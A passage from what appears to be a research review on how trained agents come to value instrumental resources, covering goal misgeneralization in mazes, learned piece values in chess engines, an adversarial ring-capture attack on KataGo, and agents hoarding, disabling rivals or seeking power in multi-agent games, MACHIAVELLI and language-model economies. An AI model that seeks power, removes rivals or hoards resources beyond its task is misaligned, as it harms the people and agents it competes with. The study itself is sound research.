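| CoinRun | the end of the level | 2% sharply reduced it; smaller shares not tried |
| Cheese in the corner | the corner | about 10% prevented it |
| Keys and chests | keys | about 10% prevented it |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a few training levels where the two goals call for different behaviour may not be enough to correct an agent that pursues the wrong one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and such levels make up only 1 percent of training. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, the mistake may never be corrected.

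Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. When they calculated the best score exactly, the most flexible version of this method prevented the failure even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. Outside a small maze, trainers usually have to estimate the best score. When the researchers used the highest score the agent had ever reached on a level as the estimate, the same version did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. If an agent has never done well in a key-rich maze, its estimated regret there is low, so the method passes over the mazes that would correct the failure.

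An agent can also cause the change that makes its habit useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples.

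It still ate some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

In this game, longer training episodes were enough. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can generally foresee which unchanging features of training will matter later. They also note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

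### Would a broadly trained system make this mistake?

Thorstad expects broad training to narrow the range of misplaced goals, and he argues that a language model is "not so likely" to hoard keys. He adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. As evidence, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the strategy, and the model rejected it because the game awards points for opened chests and none for keys.

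That answer shows that the model could apply a rule it had been told, but it doesn't show what the model would do while playing. People can make mistakes that they are able to explain, as the professor did when he walked up to the closed entrance.

The argument from broad training is stronger, but it depends on what the training includes. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 different levels. If keys are scarce in every level, training on another 100,000 like them will not teach an agent when to stop collecting keys. Thorstad could reply that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge has many descriptions of useless keys in its training data. Experiments would need to test whether those descriptions govern the model's actions.

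Later training may not remove an early preference either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then trained 96 of them on a second target. When tested with pairs of objects, the agents chose fairly consistently. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Agents still preferred features of their first target after training on the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. When the targets shared a feature, the agents learned a much weaker preference for the new feature. The agents had been rewarded directly for reaching their first target, so the result is about how long old goals last, not how a means becomes a goal.

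*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing Thorstad's claim. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of its moves were wasteful, but three quarters of those went toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

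The instructions explained at some length how keys open doors, which may have encouraged the model to fetch one, and the researchers had set it to reason only briefly. It also left the useless key alone in 83 percent of runs, so "not so likely" fairly describes its behaviour in that maze. But Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model went for the key because of associations it had acquired in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, which would make broad training the source of the mistake.

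## Chess and Go programs: material, mobility and territory

Chess programs are easier to study than the maze agent because many of them store piece values as numbers that anyone can read.

They need such numbers because a chess game is too long to calculate to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the typical number of legal moves at about 30. One move by each side therefore gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

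### Shannon's formula

Shannon proposed that a program should search a few moves ahead and then score the positions it reaches with a formula:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's, so taking a pawn is worth as much as keeping one. The first six letters cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i cover doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. The letter m covers mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's 200 points make checkmate outweigh everything else.

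The weights summarize human players' experience. Players have used the values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 since the eighteenth century, according to *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026). Shannon described such principles as generalizations from many games, with only statistical validity, and called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

Suppose it is White's turn. White has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c7, a rook on d8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The formula gives:

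| Term | White | Black | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings, queens and rooks | 1 of each | 1 of each | 0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 32 | 40 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | −1.3 |

By this score, Black is ahead by a little more than a pawn. But White can force checkmate in two moves. White's queen gives check on e8, and Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. White's rook then recaptures on e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

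A program that searched only as far as Black's reply would find White ten points down in material and reject the queen move. One that searched far enough to reach the mate would count Black's king as lost, and those 200 points would far outweigh the queen. Such a program counts material only in the positions where its search stops, so, as Shannon wrote, it will readily sacrifice a queen, provided that the gain comes within its computing limits.

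Shannon also warned against applying the formula in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, White is a queen ahead for only a moment. The program should follow such lines until the position is fairly quiet before counting the pieces. The formula then measures advantages that should outlast the search. Keramati and colleagues' formula for human planning has the same structure, with a few foreseen steps followed by a stored value.

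### The values that AlphaZero learned

Shannon thought his program's chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes. He considered having a second program adjust the weights based on game results, but found no practical way to do it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns everything but the rules by playing against itself. Its neural network learns to predict who will win and which moves its own search will favour. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and AlphaZero receives no reward for capturing or keeping pieces.

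Pieces nevertheless turn out to have much the same worth in its games as in human ones. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move. They then fitted a much simpler predictor of the result:

g(s) = tanh(w · d)

Here d lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has in position s, together with a constant, and w lists the weight of each. Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that brought g closest to the actual results, then divided them by the weight of a pawn. The resulting values describe how much each piece helped AlphaZero to win, and are not stored inside its network.

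Tomašev and colleagues also trained new versions of AlphaZero from scratch on altered rules, and the values changed with the rules:

| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

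The more freely pawns can move, the more they are worth relative to the other pieces. A player who used ordinary piece values in the variant where pawns can move sideways would refuse to trade a knight for two pawns, expecting to lose about one pawn's worth of material. Under the variant's rules, the trade gains 0.2 of a pawn, and the version of AlphaZero trained on those rules often made such trades.

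Even under ordinary rules, these values are averages over very different positions. Tang and colleagues defined a piece's worth as the change in a chess engine's score when the piece is removed from the board, and trained a network to predict this. The network predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns for a black bishop in a position where White's pawns blocked its diagonal. It predicted 9.5 pawns for a bishop on the same square in another position, where it was helping an attack.

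Like the maze agent's keys, these resources all serve one goal, here winning at chess, so a program that values rooks does not have a general preference for power. Mobility looks more like power because it measures how many options a player has, but those options also lie within a single game with a single goal. Chess adds a detailed record of how a learner comes to value the means to its goal.

### When material and mobility appear

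McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed this learning over a million training steps. They first looked for human concepts in the network's internal activity. For each concept, such as a mobility score computed by the chess engine Stockfish 8, they used up to 100,000 positions to fit a weighted sum of one layer's activity that predicted the score. They penalized large weights so that the prediction had to rely on a small part of the network, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

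The predictions of Stockfish's overall score were poor until about 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, predictions from the tenth layer onward explained more than three quarters of the variation in the score.

A concept can be present in a network without affecting its evaluations, so McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. They tracked how much weight each concept received in the prediction.

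| Training steps | What helped to predict the network's estimate |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | material |
| 32,000 and later | king safety, threats and mobility as well |
| 128,000 | piece values close to the conventional ones |

Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied sample games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely, while the 32,000-step version evaluated it well and won games by exploiting the difference.

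This order fits the premise that learning first strengthens whatever helps in many situations, since an extra piece is an advantage in most positions. But material is also easier to detect than king safety, because the network's input shows directly which pieces are on the board. Ease of learning could therefore produce the same order. The method also measures only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so the network might be using something that tends to accompany the human concept. Kramnik's assessment is useful here because it concerns how the program played.

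### How search and stored values divide the work

For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The probabilities determine which moves the search examines first, and the estimate saves the program from playing each line out to the end. The search follows many possible continuations, evaluates the positions where they stop and uses the results to update its estimates of the moves that led there. AlphaZero then plays the move it examined most often. During training, the network also learns to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from better probabilities, and the network can suggest moves without search that it previously needed search to find.

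How much the network has to evaluate by itself depends on how the search works. McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero's internal activity to predict Stockfish's score, then looked at the positions where the prediction was far more favourable to White than the actual score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula can leave out captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

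Search adds a lot of strength. Elo ratings measure how well players do against each other, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program with a rating of 1,658 when it plays the network's preferred move, and 3,251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points.

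Better stored judgment still helps a program that searches. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed around the geometry of the board. With this network, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gained more than 100 rating points and went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a program could play chess if all the searching was done in advance. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores. The program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest.

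Ruoss and colleagues' chess model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memory of particular positions can't explain its strength, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. Against other programs, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games that programs would play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

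Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that put several programs on a single scale:

| Program | Playing the network's preferred move | Choosing by the network's estimates of the result | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Their own network scored 2,299 in this tournament, and Stockfish scored 2,711 with the settings used to produce the training data. Stored judgment therefore accounts for much of a program's strength, but even a short search adds more than 400 points.

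The searchless program also had trouble finishing won games. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so mate in three and mate in five received the same score. The program could switch between winning plans from move to move, and sometimes it drew or even lost. This happened because its scores didn't favor faster wins, though the behavior resembles that of an agent that would rather hold an advantage than use it. Ruoss and colleagues addressed the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions, which reintroduced some search.

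Later networks are somewhat stronger. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) scored 2,347 with a single evaluation per move and 2,385 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale. With a single evaluation per move, it used about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' network.

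Their network's evaluations also reflected much more than a piece count. In one game, Leela was defending a losing position against Stockfish and built a fortress, an arrangement that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its position as practically won. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, without any search, put the probability of a draw at 76 percent, and the game was drawn. In another position, it gave Black a 40 percent chance of winning by trapping a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, Black's chance fell to 17 percent, although White now had less material.

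In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a Leela network rated 2,374 when playing without search and trained it further through self-play, also without search. The best version gained about 17 rating points. The original network solved 99.9 percent of mate-in-one positions but only 58 percent of mate-in-five positions. Training it on puzzles alone raised its overall puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its playing strength by about 260 points.

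Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because claims of grandmaster strength rest on fast online games and contests between programs, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on a separate scale for computer programs.

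### Planning inside the network

A network run without the search program may still be planning, because it could have learned to look ahead by itself while it evaluates a position.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela looks ahead on tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a different position and measured how much less likely the correct move became. The effect was unusually large at squares where later moves in the solution would land. Blocking a single connection that carried information between such squares also had an unusually large effect. A simple predictor trained on the network's activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

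These puzzles are hard to solve without looking ahead, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which planning requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looked depended heavily on the position.

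The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained without a model of the game. The researchers found representations of future moves in the agent's internal activity and watched them develop into plans. When they altered these representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to do better with extra time to compute. The agent's method resembled a search that works forward and backward at once.

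This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's doubt that model-free training would produce an agent without planning. It also means we can't conclude that an agent acts from habit just because its designers gave it no search procedure.

A network that looks ahead may still act on a stored preference. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues (2025) examined puzzles where one of Leela's networks found the winning move in its middle layers but didn't play it. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and concluded that learned preferences had overridden the network's look-ahead, not that look-ahead had failed. In Miłosz and colleagues' account of the result, the final layers favoured safer moves, and counteracting this bias recovered most of the suppressed wins.

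*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar mistake in a position where White had mate in one. Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute this preference to an excessive weight on defence. Caution is useful in most chess positions, but here it counted against a move that wins at once.

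### Go groups that only look safe

In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Territory counts directly toward the final score, unlike material in chess, but a player can keep it only if the surrounding stones survive. A Go program usually can't search far enough to determine which groups are safe, so it needs a stored way to estimate this.

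Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a serious error in that judgment. They trained a program to attack the Go program KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it before KataGo defends it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

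More search does not reliably prevent the loss. The attack can succeed even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move. Search would reveal the danger if it followed the right line as far as the capture, but the network guides which lines the search follows and evaluates the position where each one stops. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the error affects both the choice of lines and the evaluations.

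One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. Other programs therefore share KataGo's weakness, and people can exploit it without superhuman calculation.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. This resembles mixing key-rich mazes into the maze agent's training, but it worked less well. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, trained the attacker further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and the attacker won 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attacker too. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

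These win rates are lower than the original 97 percent, so the added training probably made the attack harder. The amount of search also varied between the tests, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from training. KataGo had learned to handle some rings but still could not reliably tell whether a ring was safe. Human players can easily handle the shapes that still defeated it correctly.

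## Multi-agent games: hoarding resources and denying them to others

In Shannon's chess formula, taking an opponent's pawn is worth as much as keeping one of your own. The same can be true wherever agents compete, so an agent may learn to keep a resource from a rival even when the agent has no use for it. In several experiments, agents learned to lock objects away, guard food or disable rivals, although these acts never directly earned a reward.

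### Locking away the ramps

The OpenAI paper *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The arena contains boxes and two ramps, which agents can drag or lock in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each time step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are hidden and lose one if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite score. The seekers can't move for the first 40 percent of the game, and nobody scores during that time. Agents get no reward for moving or locking objects.

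Both teams learned by playing each other, and each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | both | few |
| Building forts from boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | hiders | about 110 million |
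| Riding on top of boxes into forts | seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking every box as well | hiders | more than 380 million |

The seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to counter forts, but the hiders needed only about 10 million to learn to counter ramps. They took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them before the seekers could move. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes, which probably helped.

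Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but the seekers learned to drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulation lets an agent grip a box and move it while standing on top. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their fort.

In a simpler arena where nobody could lock the ramp, the hiders pulled it into their room and then blocked the doors with boxes. The hiders never used the ramp and gained only by keeping it from the seekers, although their behavior looks like hoarding.

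The agents didn't always learn to deny each other tools. When every game had the same number of agents and boxes, the same starting positions and no walls, they never got past the second stage.

In another variant, the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and boxed them in. Trapping a rival gives more general control than locking up a ramp, since it would also stop the rival from doing almost anything else.

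### Scarcity and the removal of rivals

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove its rival from the game. Firing earns no points. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, then trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination.

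Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing the rival brought no benefit and the agents did not learn to do it.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more. Aiming takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples, and the benefit comes later. Suppose an agent that fires gives up one apple now and gets two extra apples 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two later apples are worth 1.64 apples now, so firing is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.24.

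Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of hitting a moving target. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Larger networks seem to have helped agents learn whichever strategy was harder to carry out, whether or not it was aggressive.

In Gathering, apples always grow back, however greedy the agents are. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game in which agents can ruin the supply. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, but only a 1 percent chance if one or two are. If none are nearby, nothing grows there for the rest of the game. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

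Groups of agents went through three phases. At first they moved at random, collected plenty of apples and soon stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. After about 900 games they were so good at finding apples that they depleted the supply, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games they began to remove rivals competing for the last few apples, and they gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful too.

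The total harvest then recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because agents that were out of the game couldn't pick apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the supply before the game ended. Conflict therefore protected the apples, though no agent had been trained to conserve them.

The agents still fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, regardless of how many others used it. Yet average earnings were highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

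### Guarded territory and unequal shares

When Perolat and colleagues let only one agent in a group of twelve use the beam, that agent kept the others out of a small territory. It maintained a healthy supply of apples there and collected more than the others, who used up the apples on most of the rest of the map.

The researchers then gave every agent the beam and added walls to the map. They measured equality with the formula

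E = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects, N is the number of agents, and the first sum covers every ordered pair of agents. If everyone collects the same amount, E is 1. If one agent in a group of four collects 70 apples and the others collect 10 each, E is 0.55.

Equality was lower when the walls made it easier to keep others out. If a region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on a map with equally rich regions, but never did on a map where one region was richer than the others. Learning first brought no lasting advantage when regions had several entrances or no walls.

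### Did the behaviour outlast its use?

These strategies are amortized because the agents did the work of finding them during training. One run of hide-and-seek needed 132 million games and 34 hours of computing to reach the ramp-locking stage, somewhat more than in the runs above. A trained hider repeats none of that work. Its network takes in what the hider can see and a memory of the game so far, and produces probabilities for its next actions. In the two apple games, agents choose the action with the highest stored value, apart from occasional random moves. They learned these values by a rule like the one in the tool-and-box example.

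None of these agents uses a search program, but their networks could still plan internally, as the Sokoban agent's did. Elaborate planning is less likely in the apple games, where the standard network had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. Leibo and colleagues note that this kind of learning is a leading theory of how animals form habits, and they interpret their model as covering only cooperation that arises "by habit".

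None of the three teams reported making these strategies useless after training to see whether the agents would keep using them.

| Game | What the researchers changed after training | What they reported | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | added hiders, ramps or boxes | the hiders' reward fell gradually | whether hiders would lock ramps that seekers could not climb |
| Gathering | matched agents from scarce and plentiful settings | how many points each type earned | whether agents from scarce settings would keep firing when apples were plentiful |
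| Common-pool game | nothing about the supply of apples | none | whether agents would keep removing rivals if apples always grew back |

The extra ramps in hide-and-seek were as dangerous to the hiders as the original two, so locking them was still useful. The Gathering matches between agents trained in scarcity and agents trained in plenty came closer to the right test, because at least one agent in each match was in an unfamiliar setting. But Leibo and colleagues didn't report how often each agent fired.

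In the common-pool game, agents that first removed rivals when apples were scarce later did so when apples were more plentiful. This happened during training, and removing a rival early may still have helped by preventing a shortage later. The change therefore may not show a habit spreading to situations where it no longer helped.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek experience helped agents learn five new tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites. After further training, these agents did slightly better on three of the tasks than agents without that experience. The researchers suspect that the agents reused ways of representing objects more than skills for handling them. The results are weak evidence either way on whether a strategy such as locking up ramps would carry over to other tasks, partly because the researchers reset the last layer of the network before the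 new training.

In all three games, control over objects or rivals went along with reward. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that power could become a goal in itself under this condition. The experiments don't show whether that happened in these games.

### Money and influence in text adventures

A ramp or a beam is useful only within its own game, but MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures resources that people would recognize as power in everyday life. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that MACHIAVELLI defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and divides it into four parts: physical energy, money, effects on well-being and social influence. Labels on each scene record how much of each kind is involved. An agent's score is the sum of these amounts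 over a whole game, averaged over several games.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared agents on ten of the adventures, setting the random agent's scores for power and ethical violations to 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for game points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm and power | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
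| Trained for points, then half steered by a classifier | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Trained for points, then fully steered by a classifier | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to act ethically | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |

The penalty works during training. A language model predicts which actions are immoral, harmful or power-seeking, and the learning method lowers their values. Steering works after training, by mixing the agent's preferences with those of a classifier that recognizes actions of a given kind:

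π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to seizing a merchant's gold and the classifier assigns it 0.1. With α set to 0.5, the agent seizes the gold with probability 0.45. Steering reduced power slightly more than the penalty did, but the agent lost most of the points it had learned to earn.

The penalty had a much better trade-off, removing about 90 percent of the extra power that training had produced while preserving about 89 percent of the extra points. Most of the extra power was therefore unnecessary, at least for an agent that could learn another way to score. The original agent may have learned to seek power generally, or it may have gained some power as a side effect of the strategies that earned points.

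Under this scoring method, an agent that survives longer passes through more scenes and could collect more of everything, which may partly explain why power and ethical violations rose by almost the same amount. Longer survival is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the penalized agent earned nearly as many points while gaining little more power than the random agent.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tested these agents on the same adventures the agents had trained on, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep collecting money in a story where money bought nothing. The Llama agents' results are even less informative, since those agents earned hardly more points than random play.

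### Rivalry between calculated strategies

Agents can have competing interests without learning a habit of competing. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents with optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Harris and simonsdsuo (*Instrumental convergence*, 2022) calculated how two agents' interests would relate in a small maze.

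One agent represents a human and the other an AI, and their goals are drawn at random, independently of each other. The human first learns the best way to pursue each goal in a world without a purposeful AI. The AI then learns the best response to what the human does, and the human never adapts. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated each agent's power for each pair of positions in the maze, using a two-agent version of Turner and colleagues' measure.

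They then correlated the two agents' power across all positions. A negative correlation means that in positions where one agent has more power, the other tends to have less.

| | Agents can occupy the same square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals are unrelated. Letting the agents block each other made far-sighted agents more opposed but short-sighted agents less so, because short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood side by side and did better apart. The AI had the most power when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

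This result is about how valuable positions are to agents that use them optimally, given the order in which the agents learned. It doesn't show that an agent with limited experience would learn to block corridors, or that it would keep blocking them once it had no reason to. The hiders that trapped the seekers did learn something similar, but their goals were directly opposed to the seekers' goals. The human's inability to adapt also matters, because a human who could respond to the AI might avoid the corridor or reach an agreement with it.

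### Language-model agents in simulated economies

Researchers have also given language models resources to share, trade or fight over. These simulations let a model take something from another agent, unlike prompts that only ask it about power. However, language models can write out their reasons before acting, which the agents in hide-and-seek and the apple games did not do. A model that writes out its reasons may be planning, so its behaviour is poor evidence of habit.

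Language-model agents also differ in when they learn. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), an overview of such simulations, the agents can remember events and revise their plans, but the underlying model stays fixed and they gain no lasting new skills. If such an agent hoards out of habit, it probably acquired the habit before the simulation began.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world need energy, and can share it with their neighbours or attack and kill them to take it. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to survive, and the agents behaved similarly when the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording. But the agents wrote about resources and energy use as they chose their moves, so they may have inferred that energy was worth having.

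Groups of language models can also exhaust a shared supply, as the apple-picking agents did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in an earlier simulation, GovSim, failed to preserve a renewable resource. But taking too much is different from hoarding or shutting others out, and it can happen simply because no agent expects the others to hold back.

The clearest comparison involving reasoning suggests that selfish behaviour may come from deliberation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes games in which players can pay into a common fund or benefit from other players' contributions without paying. Traditional language models almost never benefited without paying, while reasoning models did so much more often. However, the two groups were different models, so other differences in training could explain the gap. A better test would have the same model play the same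 game with and without written reasoning.

Working in a group may also change how agents behave. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents found solutions that were less ethical but more effective, and warned that agents individually trained to be safe could still act badly together. The result does not show whether the teams acted this way out of habit or by planning.

More detailed simulations could help separate the two. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a town of 100 language-model agents that runs for 26 simulated weeks and records every transaction. In a town like this, researchers could turn off written reasoning, close the shops and see whether the agents kept trying to earn money.

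## Rats that keep pressing the lever: outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation is a standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. Psychologists make the result unwanted and see whether the animal keeps performing the action. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then take the lever away and either let the rat eat its fill or pair the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they put the lever back and count the presses, without delivering any food.

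Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, sets out the two theories that the test was meant to separate. In Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a link between the lever and pressing. That link doesn't include the food, so a rat that has come to dislike the food should press as often as before. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, so the rat should press less.

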